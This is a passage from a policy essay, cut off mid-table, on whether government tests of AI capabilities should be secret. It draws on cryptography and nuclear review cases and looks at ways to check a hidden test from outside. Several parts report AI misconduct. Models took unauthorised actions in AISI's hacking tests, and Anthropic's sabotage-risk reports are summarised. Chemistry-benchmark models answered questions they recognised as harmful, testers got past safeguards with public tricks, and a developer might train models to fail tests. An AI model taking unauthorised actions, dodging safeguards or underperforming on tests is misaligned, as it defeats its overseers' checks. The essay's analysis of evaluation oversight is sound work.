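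DeepSeek in effect disagreed, since its own results put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's published table helps explain the disagreement. In it, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, was one point behind on another and five points behind on SWE-bench Verified. It lost badly on only three, by 14 points on a hacking test, 16 on PortBench and 17 on the ARC puzzles. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. If it applied that rule to these nine alone, those three benchmarks carried half the weight.

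This has several possible explanations. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that flattered its model, or the model may have been trained on some of the public questions. The mathematics tests may also have been too easy to separate strong models, since all four models scored 90 per cent or more on them. In each of these cases, CAISI's lower estimate is the better one. Alternatively, CAISI's weighting may have exaggerated a real but narrower weakness. Outsiders can debate these explanations because CAISI published its weights, scores and settings, and because they can download the model and rerun much of the test.

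Outside researchers can't check PortBench's tasks as they can those in SWE-bench Verified. If some PortBench tasks required a detail that the instructions never mentioned, as some in SWE-bench Verified did, nobody outside would know. CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench and its scoring method, but news of the publication halt came about five weeks later.

CAISI also disclosed that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, tools and computing budget. It used the same limits for all models, which is fair for ranking them but can understate what any one of them can do. It allowed one million weighted tokens for a hacking task, while Britain's AISI had seen a model keep progressing up to 100 million tokens on its simulated company network. A lower budget is fine for measuring a lag between countries,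 but it would be dangerous to mistake the result for the limit of the model's hacking ability. Readers can avoid that mistake only because CAISI published the budget.

A published result can persuade people for reasons unrelated to its quality. Budd's letter, for example, cites the evaluation without discussing its method.

### What a cleared panel got right about Skipjack

In an older case from cryptography, a government let a few outsiders review a secret and later made it public. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using Skipjack, a classified cipher from the National Security Agency. The government would keep copies of the chips' keys in escrow so that police with legal authority could listen in. Many cryptographers distrusted a cipher they couldn't read, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it.

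The panel published an interim report that July. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, against 56 bits for the standard cipher of the day. If computing costs halved every 18 months, trying every Skipjack key would become as cheap as trying every 56-bit key was in 1993 after

(80 − 56) × 1.5 = 36 years.

The panel saw no significant risk that the cipher would be broken by brute force within 30 to 40 years, or by a shortcut attack. It also judged that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret.

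The five cleared reviewers, who worked for a few weeks with the agency's help, reached the right answer about Skipjack. Soon after the agency declassified the cipher in June 1998, the cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack faster than trying every key, but it worked only on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. The full cipher remained secure in practice. The reviewers did much better than a 5 per cent chance each would suggest, although the agency had tested the cipher heavily before they arrived and there may have been no serious flaw to find.

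The open analysts showed that the margin of safety was only one round, and they helped develop a general technique, impossible differential cryptanalysis, that other researchers later used against other ciphers. A classified review could also have found the thin margin, but it would have done much less for the field.

The serious flaw was outside the cipher. The chip attached a short field to each call that let police recover the key, and the receiving chip refused to work unless the field passed a check. The check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random fields until a false one passed, which took about

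2¹⁶ = 65,536

attempts on average, or less than an hour on his equipment. Two people could then use the government's strong cipher while keeping the police out. Officials replied that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap had simpler ways of doing it, which was fair, but the escrow system still failed at the job for which the government had built it.

Blaze, who had no access to the secret cipher, experimented with a prototype device and seems to have asked a question that the cipher's reviewers had not yet answered. The reviewers knew that the wider system mattered and planned a later report on it, but they started with the part that worried the public. A cleared panel reviewing the library test might likewise confirm that all twenty answer keys are correct and never ask why five successes in ten should be the standard.

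The case of Skipjack, a classified cipher, supports limited secrecy better than full secrecy. A small panel could judge the cipher, and an outsider found the flaw in the system that used it once he could handle a working device. The secret ciphers in TETRA police radios went decades without comparable public review and turned out much worse.

### Peer review inside the fence

A defender of closed venues can point out that classified work has its own peer review, some of it demanding. The American nuclear weapons programme is the best example. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, have competed since the 1950s and check each other's work. The country stopped explosive testing in 1992, and since the mid-1990s the laboratory directors have assessed every year whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. The government also brings in outsiders with clearances.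 In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of warheads last. An unclassified summary reported that most types last at least a century, without explaining how to build a warhead.

Los Alamos's review of Livermore designs is a strong argument against the idea that secret science must be bad science. The reviewers know far more about a Livermore design than any open community could, and they have institutional reasons to find fault with it. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, each reviewer has a high chance of finding a given flaw, and the two groups are at least partly independent.

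Classified review has missed large mistakes. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, and it produced a great deal of extra fusion fuel. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody with the necessary clearance had corrected the assumption, and the scientists discovered the error only when the bomb exploded. This one case is little evidence of how often reviewers caught such errors beforehand.

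AI testers rarely get a measurement that decisive. If an agency wrongly reports that a model can't break into company networks, it may learn the truth only when criminals use a model to do so, and even then it may not know which model they used. As far as the public knows, the classified benchmark also has no rival team like Livermore. The weapons laboratories have thousands of staff and decades of practice. Britain's AISI, the American national laboratories and the NSA could provide rival teams for AI tests, but officials haven't said they have asked anyone to do so. A cleared outsider can also usefully check whether a redaction hides what officials say it does, but that is different from trying to break the test.

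A second team would be most useful if it drew out the model's abilities before seeing the first team's methods. If each team had a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, two independent teams would both miss it only 9 per cent of the time. If the second team began with the first team's instructions, it would probably fail in the same places.

Two separate reviews also let an agency estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a secret test and the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team caught half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably catches about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The agency could publish that number without revealing any questions. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to find and miss the same flaws, so the agency should recruit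 the second team from a different laboratory and preferably a different profession.

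## Whether governments, companies and the public accept tests they cannot see

A second cleared team could make a secret test more accurate, but outsiders would have only the agency's word that it had, and they might refuse to rely on even a correct result. Premise 5 therefore has to count lost legitimacy as well as lost accuracy. Here, a test is legitimate when the people affected by its result have good reason to accept it. Compliance alone doesn't make a test legitimate, since a company may submit to a test it distrusts out of fear of the government.

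The Clipper chip shows that an accurate review does not guarantee acceptance. Cleared reviewers correctly judged its secret cipher to be strong, but hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. Most critics objected to the government holding the keys, so publishing the cipher would probably not have made the chip succeed. Similarly, someone could agree that the NSA measures hacking ability very well and still object to the NSA deciding how to act on the results.

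### When a secret can be legitimate

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the general problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens have to know what their government is doing to judge it, but with some policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009). For example, a public hearing on which houses the police should search would warn the occupants, and the police would find the houses empty.

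Thompson's solution is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", a phrase Mokrosinska (2018) takes up in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*. Officials keep the details secret but argue in public about whether to keep secrets of that kind. Thompson had already worked out a fuller version with Amy Gutmann, which Sagar quotes and then criticises in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. In that version, officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and they must admit that they are hiding something. Citizens can decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards. For the library test, a legislature could debate, without anyone describing a network, whether the tester may hide her practice networks for two years.

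Three parts of the American review do very differently by this standard.

| Condition | Classified benchmark | Framework for companies | Halt on CAISI's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials hide only the details | Mostly met | Not met, because the rules are the policy | Not met |
| Officials admit the secret | Met | Met | Not met until a newspaper reported it |
| Citizens can decide beforehand | Barely met | Not met | Not met |
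| Citizens can review it later | No known date | No known date, though a court may order release | No known date |

The benchmark comes out best because Trump announced in a published order that it would be classified, so anyone could object. The debate beforehand was mostly among his advisers. He rejected an earlier version hours before a planned signing ceremony, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, and the dispute that reached the press was about whether the government should get models for 90 days or 30, and hardly about secrecy.

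Congress could hold the missing debate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. If Congress passed such a law with a clause classifying the benchmark, the benchmark would come close to meeting Thompson's standard even if none of its tasks were published.

Sagar doubts that such debates restrain officials much. The officials who hold a secret also decide how much they can safely say about the reasons for it, so citizens may get only vague explanations. His example is the total budget of the American intelligence agencies, which officials refused for decades to publish. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that publishing a single figure would prompt questions about why it had gone up or down, and that these would "very shortly" lead to the details.

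Colby's warning has not come true. In 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress required the government to publish the total. The government has published it every year since and still classifies nearly all of the breakdown. Sagar was right that citizens could not check Colby's warning, but legislators could overrule it. His objection is also somewhat weaker for AI tests, because people other than officials can judge what a disclosure would do. Britain's AISI publishes how far American models get through a simulated attack on a company network, so anyone can ask why the US government can't publish similar figures.

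Mokrosinska is more favourable to secrecy than Thompson. She starts from the common view that a democratic government's decisions bind people because of who made them and how, whether or not each citizen has examined and approved them. If so, citizens can authorise the rules under which officials decide and leave the contents of their decisions to them. She limits this to secrets that the public knows exist, and requires overseers who can see the contents and check that officials follow the rules.

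She also considers the objection that a secret directive can't guide anyone, and answers that it has to reach only the people it is meant to guide, so instructions for spies need to reach only spies. In the American review, NSA staff apply the threshold, so in principle they could be the only people who know it. The framework tells developers when to hand over a model and for how long, so it has to reach every developer who might build one, and in August it reached only some of them. On her account, a secret benchmark could therefore be legitimate if the overseers did their job, but the withheld framework fails even her fairly permissive test.

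### The random-number generator with a hidden key

Other governments have a particular reason to be wary of the NSA, which protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator the agency designed, involved both jobs. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator holds a secret number s and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve on which mathematicians have defined a way of adding points together. Writing s·P for P added to itself s times, and x( ) for a point's first coordinate, each step gives

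output = x(s·Q), next secret = x(s·P).

Nobody knows a practical way to work back from s·Q to s. But suppose whoever chose the two points also knows a number d for which P = d·Q. He can multiply the output point by d and get

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P,

which gives him the next secret, and with it every later number. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so he has to try at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities first, which is easy work for an ordinary computer.

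The NSA supplied the points without showing how it had chosen them. ISO standardised the generator in November 2005, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, and NIST followed in June 2006. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference that whoever chose the points could know d. They did not claim that anyone knew it, and the generator stayed in the standards. The security company RSA had built it into BSAFE, a widely used encryption library.

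In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. One described the start of the effort to get a standard adopted as "a challenge in finesse". That month NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance. In July 2014, outside experts who reviewed NIST's work told it to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. NIST finished revising the guidance in June 2015, and ISO also withdrew the generator.

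This case counts against both sides. Two standards bodies, one of them an open consensus body, adopted a generator that cryptographers now treat as backdoored, so an open process guarantees very little. But two outsiders found the danger within two years because they could read the standard. They could not find out whether anyone held d. The agency could have ruled that out by choosing the points with a public method that leaves no room for a hidden number, but neither ISO nor NIST required it to. The choice of tasks in an AI test is just as hard to check from outside. A reader who learns only that a model scored "below" the threshold can't tell whether the tester left out an ability that the tester's own agency would like to use.

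### Two ciphers that allies refused

The NSA published two more designs, SIMON and SPECK, in the summer of 2013. Both are ciphers for small, cheap devices, SIMON for hardware and SPECK for software. Anyone could read the designs and try to break them, so the dispute that followed was about the agency's reasons for thinking them safe, most of which it did not disclose.

The agency had good reason to want an international standard. A country that dislikes another's cipher can block products that contain it, but under World Trade Organization agreements, governments are expected to base such rules on international standards where they exist. Ashur and Luykx add that NIST had by then told the agency to get its algorithms vetted outside. The United States proposed the two ciphers to ISO in October 2014, and voting lasted three and a half years.

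| When | Who voted, and on what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Four national bodies, on whether to proceed | United States and Russia for, Germany and Norway against |
| April 2016 | Experts in a straw poll, on a second draft | 16 for, 8 against, 8 abstentions |
| Early 2017 | National bodies, on the first formal draft | 15 for, 8 against, 26 abstentions |
| Mid-2017 | National bodies, on the second | 15 for, 7 against |
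| February 2018 | National bodies, on the third | 14 for, 8 against |
| April 2018 | Sixteen countries meeting in Wuhan | 8 to cancel, 4 for another draft, 4 abstentions |

A draft needed two thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. It got 65 per cent, then 68, then 64, so one or two countries decided the outcome each time.

Many of the experts wanted a design rationale, the document in which designers usually explain their choices and the attacks they tried. The agency's delegates said they could not release internal analysis, but at a 2017 meeting in New Zealand they handed out a 22-page explanation, and they dropped the weakest versions of the ciphers. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* reports that Japan, Germany and Israel still voted against the remaining versions.

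The explanation did not satisfy them, largely because it relied on attacks that outsiders had already published. The main technical dispute was about the security margin, the share of a cipher's scrambling rounds that the best attack can't yet get through. If an attack breaks 30 rounds of a 40-round cipher, the margin is 25 per cent. The designers claimed margins averaging about 30 per cent and never under 25. ISO experts combined the designers' own figures and got less than 20 per cent for every version of SPECK. The designers replied that the experts had mistaken a deliberately pessimistic allowance for an exact value, and they halved the allowance in the next edition. It is hard to say which side was right without the internal analysis.

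Most of the distrust had older causes. Schneier (2017), in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*, traces it to the Snowden documents, which included budget papers seeking money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". According to a Reuters investigation carried in The Fiscal Times, delegates from Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The NSA assured ISO in writing that it knew of no technique that it or anyone else could use to exploit the ciphers. Opponents who attended a meeting in Berlin say NSA delegates would not answer when asked whether the agency knew of unpublished attacks.

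The ciphers may well be sound. Tech Monitor reported that Schneier, a cryptographer and frequent critic of the NSA, doubted that they contained backdoors. The working group said that cancelling the project was not a judgment of their security or quality, but that, given what its members knew, the ciphers did "not enjoy the level of confidence required". This is probably the clearest example of experts rejecting a possibly correct result because they could not see the reasoning behind it.

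The votes also show a good deal of acceptance. Fourteen or fifteen countries approved each formal draft, though some national bodies approve by default when they lack the expertise to judge. Ashur was one of the leading opponents, as part of the Belgian delegation, so his account is not neutral. Russia initially supported the American proposal while Germany and Norway resisted it, so the countries did not divide along alliance lines.

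### Whether an ally would rely on an NSA designation

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She gives little evidence, but the two standards cases support her prediction. They also suggest why improving the test might not help.

Suppose a Danish ministry thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. The NSA's test puts 5 per cent of dangerous models below the threshold, and 95 per cent of safe ones. If the ministry trusts the agency completely, a verdict of "below" reduces its estimate of the danger to

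(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 2 per cent.

Now suppose the ministry thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the agency would announce "below" whatever it found, perhaps because it wanted to keep using the ability. That verdict would then leave the ministry's estimate at about 10 per cent. A "below" result from a cruder Danish test that missed three times as many dangerous models would lower it to about 6 per cent. The ministry would do better to rely on its own test, and improving the NSA's accuracy would hardly change that, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the agency's honesty.

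The NSA went to ISO because trade rules may require a country to justify ignoring an international standard. The agency's classified benchmark also lacks that advantage, so a foreign regulator could demand its own examination of a model that had already passed the American test, and the developer could not avoid it by showing the regulator the results.

Many allied governments would probably care less about the verdict than about getting the model early, so that they could repair their own networks. Trump's order gives early access to "trusted partners". Before the order, Anthropic had shared a preview of Claude Mythos with about 150 organisations, which it could choose itself. The government now helps choose the partners and withholds their names. It is unclear from the public record whether a Canadian electricity company or a German ministry could be among them.

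An ally can still ask a developer directly for access, as Britain does, but that access then depends partly on Washington. In June, Anthropic suspended two models worldwide after a directive from the Commerce Department. A few days later, Hickok warned that few foreign businesses would depend heavily on models that someone could shut off overnight. A government that gets early access as a favour will also find it awkward to question the test, so it may accept the test without being given a reason to.

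### Companies outside the meeting, and inside it

The August meeting mainly made smaller developers worry about the market. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports, citing a person familiar with the briefing, that only a handful of companies attended. Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Developers of open models don't know whether they could submit one even if they wanted approval.

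Small developers have mixed interests, because a company that stays outside the review also avoids the delay, and some observers think this will help laboratories trying to catch up. Nolan quotes no small developer by name, so it is hard to tell how widespread the complaint is. The critics she names come from policy groups with different politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, says a rulebook that only tech companies know "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, considers the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

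Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, points out that only the later part of the review is voluntary. A developer can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can still label it a covered frontier model, using a benchmark that the developer "can't see or contest". He is right about the label, but developers could still help choose the rules of the review, because Trump told the agencies to design the framework with industry.

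Developers might decline the rest for ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose a company would gain $12 million from joining, in early warnings about flaws and goodwill with officials, and would lose $60 million if a designation delayed its release. It should join only if the chance of designation is below

12 / 60 = 20 per cent.

If the threshold is secret, a company with a harmless model can't show that its chance of a delay is low, so it may stay away from a voluntary review. Publishing the threshold would reassure that company, but it would also warn the developer of a plainly dangerous model to expect a delay, and that developer might stay away instead. Publishing it would therefore improve a voluntary review but not make it reliable.

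So far the large developers have not declined closed testing. The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, and five leading developers had already let CAISI test their models. Outsiders cannot tell why the companies agreed. They may trust the testers, whom they have worked with for up to two years, but they may also have government contracts to protect, or remember what happened to Anthropic in June.

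Even people who welcomed the order saw that confidence in its approach might be a problem. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that praised the classified benchmark as an important step. Rosen thought that confidence would depend on balancing national security against transparency and congressional oversight. Her colleague Theo Bearman noted that independent evaluators apparently had no part in the benchmarking and asked the government to include qualified ones. A reputable outside evaluator would give a developer some assurance even if the tasks stayed secret.

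### What allies accept from each other

Defenders of closed testing have a good reply to much of this. An ally may trust a small classified programme that includes its own scientists more than an open standard it has to negotiate with rivals. ISO's AI committee includes China, and a country that wanted weak tests could argue for vague wording at every stage. Britain has exchanged classified nuclear weapons information with the United States under a treaty since 1958, which no open committee could have arranged.

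Joint testing of AI models is the most direct evidence. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and they published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and each institute largely ran its own. The institutes were fairly candid in the November report, writing that in most cases the American testers had got past the model's safeguards with tricks that were already public.

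These tests are good evidence that close allies can share access to unreleased models and combine their findings. They are weaker evidence for classified testing, because the institutes published their reports and neither government had to rely on a verdict it could not examine. Britain had its own testers, its own tasks and a copy of the American results. In terms of the Danish example, Britain had both tests. A country without a testing institute would have a much weaker position inside the same alliance.

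CAISI stopped reporting on particular models in June, but its partner AISI has continued. In its August account of the incident in its hacking tests, AISI named the American models responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5 (17 unauthorised actions) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2). If American officials come to see such reports as a security problem, they could ask AISI to stop publishing them in exchange for access, and a British minister might reasonably agree. That would make the partnership closer but leave the British public knowing less.

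Even governments that have long shared intelligence do not always accept each other's judgement about a risk. In January 2020 the British government, advised by its own cyber security agency, decided that it could manage the risk of letting the Chinese company Huawei supply part of its 5G telephone network. American officials rejected that conclusion and kept pressing Britain to change its decision. Britain did so in July, after new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The comparison with AI evaluation is imperfect because the dispute also involved trade policy.

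### What the public accepts

The public sometimes accepts tests it can't see. People use bank cards every day, although the laboratories that test the chips by attacking them keep their methods private. Most customers have never heard of these laboratories and have little need to judge the tests, because they trust their bank, which usually refunds them if a thief succeeds. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the developer offers the hospital no comparable refund.

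Airport security is a closer comparison. American investigators try to carry fake weapons and explosives past the screeners, and the government classifies the details. Passengers tolerate this, and few would want a published list of the hiding places that worked. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got through in 67 of 70 attempts. Within hours, the secretary of homeland security reassigned the acting head of the screening agency.

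People kept flying after that, probably because they could see that attacks on aircraft were rare. The testers worked for the department's inspector general, who did not run the checkpoints and had no reason to exaggerate their performance. Passengers therefore had some grounds for trusting the test while its contents were secret, although they did not know until the leak that the screening was failing it.

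## Ways to protect hazardous details and still allow outside checks

An independent inspector can make a secret test more trustworthy. But if premise 4 is true, no arrangement less restrictive than a closed venue, including the use of an inspector, would work as well for AI tests.

To compare the alternatives, suppose the tester has changed the library test. Seventeen of its twenty networks are still invented, but three now copy the control systems of real water companies, each with an unrepaired flaw. She has to keep those three from attackers and all twenty out of training data. The threshold is still ten, and the model has again scored twelve. An alternative does as well as a closed venue if attackers learn no more from it and the score is as reliable.

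### Public rules and hidden questions

She could publish the rules of the review and keep the networks secret. De Mooy points out that export controls on computing hardware and encryption work this way. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded two published limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, the department replaced the speed limit with new limits that the A800 exceeded.

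Nvidia designed the A800 chip to fit under the line, which could seem like an argument for secret thresholds, but everyone could see what Nvidia had done, and officials corrected the rule. The larger problem for AI is that a developer might train a model to fail on two or three kinds of practice network without making it any less dangerous to a hospital, whereas the A800 really was slower at what the limit measured. That favours De Mooy's idea of using a public threshold only to decide which models to examine.

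De Mooy would also publish a fixed list of possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Developers could then predict whether they faced a review, and members of Congress could notice one that had dragged on, but none of this would help anyone find errors in a test's answer key.

Publishing scores while hiding the questions gives outsiders a little more information. NIST began a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Data providers contribute a dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. NIST (2026) says the programme is meant to prevent contamination and to accommodate data "where public distribution is undesired". Anyone who accepts the rules can take part.

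NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, which agencies must safeguard although it is not classified. This is the kind of middle ground that premise 4 rules out. However, NIST's road map lists adequate security for such data as a feature of the finished programme. The programme started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video events, and results from one model. So far NIST has shown that it can keep test questions secret and publish scores, but not that it could safely hold details of a flaw in a water company's systems.

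DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, is closer to dangerous material. The data company Scale AI built it with CAISSI, the renamed testing centre, which chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about processes that could be used for good or harm, such as synthesis methods. Scale says it keeps the questions private to avoid contamination, because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely.

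Scale tested about 30 frontier models and published the main findings. Models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best about 67 per cent. Models often recognised a question as potentially harmful and answered anyway. Researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Developers can use that finding to improve their safeguards, and an attacker could learn most of it by asking a model a few questions.

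Outsiders still can't check the 600 questions. Scale says experts with doctorates reviewed them, but FrontierMath had errors even though experts wrote its questions. Scale is also not entirely neutral, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. Scale could reduce both worries by letting a few chemists with no stake in any developer read a random sample.

When a test's questions are secret, readers also can't see how hard the tester tried. The STREAM standard addresses this with a three-page template that a developer can fill in for each chemical or biological test. For the library test, a similar form would give the number of networks, the rule of five successes in ten, the kinds of tools the model had, the scores of people without AI, and the threshold. It would also show that the model solved three networks in a chat window and twelve with better tools,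 so a reader could spot a false negative caused by weak elicitation.

The form doesn't prove that its entries are true, and a developer can fill it in accurately for a badly designed test. Cyber testers would also have to adapt the form to protect the exact instructions given to the model.

### Readers who see the full text

When a company cuts passages from a report, readers can't tell whether it was withholding dangerous information or hiding something embarrassing. Anthropic has tried to solve this by showing the full text to METR, a testing organisation. In 2025 it wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against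 the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the cuts to Anthropic's report were small and mostly covered how the company trains its models. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut in place, which gave readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere. METR also asked for a summary of one passage because its own conclusions depended on it. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective computing power behind the model, but left out the number.

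Anthropic cut five passages from its next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm and tell the public little about the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. Anthropic had cut four to protect intellectual property and only one for public safety, and METR suggested adding "operational security" to the reason for that one. In this report at least, information hazards accounted for a minority of the cuts, and the public knows that only because an outsider read the full text.

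A reader with this kind of access can also catch mistakes. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and wrote that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%", so the other answers did not rule out a substantial chance that the model met the threshold. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report.

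The same review exposed a gap in the arrangement. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any cuts in that section, but it relied on a lot of evidence that it had never put in the report, and METR did not judge whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Information omitted from the first draft never has to be redacted, so the reader has to check for omissions as well as redactions.

Each person given the hazardous details is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

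METR could not do this job for the American classified benchmark unless its staff had clearances. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes one solution, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would run the tests for the Defense Department. Contracts limit what these non-profit centres may do for anyone else, so AI developers don't pay them.

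Government agencies would still write the benchmark. A developer would give its model directly to a research centre, which would test it on an isolated network, keep the full logs and report "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold" for each standard. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea because a tester who suspects that the tests didn't bring out the model's full abilities would not have to call it safe.

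FAS puts the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations. Once the programme is running, each evaluation would cost between about $0.7 million and $3.3 million. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres each year. FAS calls these estimates rough because the department does not publish the figures needed for better ones. Even the lowest estimate, $20 million a year, is twice the testing centre's current budget of $10 million.

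This arrangement would let competent critics examine the NSA's benchmark, provided the centres may report faults in the tests as well as results. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay the centres and receive their reports, which would be classified. The public would learn nothing unless officials released a summary. The Danish ministry from the previous section, which doubts the agency's honesty more than its skill, might be only slightly reassured.

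### Enclaves, fingerprints and delays

Some newer methods would let outsiders rely less on what any reader tells them. One uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, even from the owner of the machine. The tester and the developer first agree on a scoring program. The chip then calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a built-in key, and both sides check the signature before sending anything. The tester sends her networks and the developer sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them, and the enclave releases only the score.

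The developer never sees the questions, and the tester never holds a copy of the model that could be stolen. This protection depends on the hardware. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD chips using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The developer or the agency would normally own the server, so one of them would have the access that the other needs protection from.

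An enclave that releases only a score also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found many of the faults in its coding benchmark by reading failed attempts. If the library tester could not read the attempts, she might never notice that she had miscopied a hidden line into an answer key. A hacking test also needs a whole practice network and many hours of computing, so enclaves currently suit question lists better.

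Fingerprints are useful without an enclave. Before the test, the tester could combine each network's files with a long random number, run them through a standard function that turns any file into a short code, and publish the twenty codes. Nobody can work back from a code to the files, and she can't change a file later without changing its code. After the test, an outside body picks five of the seventeen invented networks at random, and she hands over their files and random numbers. If four of the seventeen had wrong answer keys, the chance of picking at least one of them would be

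1 − (13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 79 per cent.

She would have to replace five networks but would lose almost nothing else. She could cheat by labelling a faulty network hazardous to keep it out of the draw, so someone with a clearance would have to check the three she held back.

In principle, a developer could go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. The developer could prove that one particular model had solved twelve of the fingerprinted networks. Long tests currently require too much computation for this to be practical. Britain's AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on its simulated company network. Even if one machine needed only a second to prove each token, which would be very fast for a frontier model, proving a single run of that length would take more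 than three years. The proof also wouldn't show whether five successes in ten was a sensible rule.

The tester could instead publish everything later. The US Federal Reserve, for example, releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. For the library test, she could publish each invented network when she retires it and each copied network some months after the water company has installed a repair. After a final date, someone outside the agency should have to approve any further secrecy. Otherwise a company that never repairs its system could keep the file secret forever.

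Delayed publication restores peer review, and testers who expect strangers to read their work will probably take more care with it. But corrections come late. The Skipjack cipher became public five years after the cleared panel reported on it. Several generations of AI models can appear in five years, so a wrong finding that a model is below the threshold could cause harm long before outsiders found the mistake. Delay also doesn't help with a biological method that stays dangerous.

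### One test under seven arrangements

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Cost it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules, secret networks | Everyone: the abilities tested, time limits and possible outcomes | Developers' uncertainty, some suspicion of favouritism | Outsiders can't find faults in the test |
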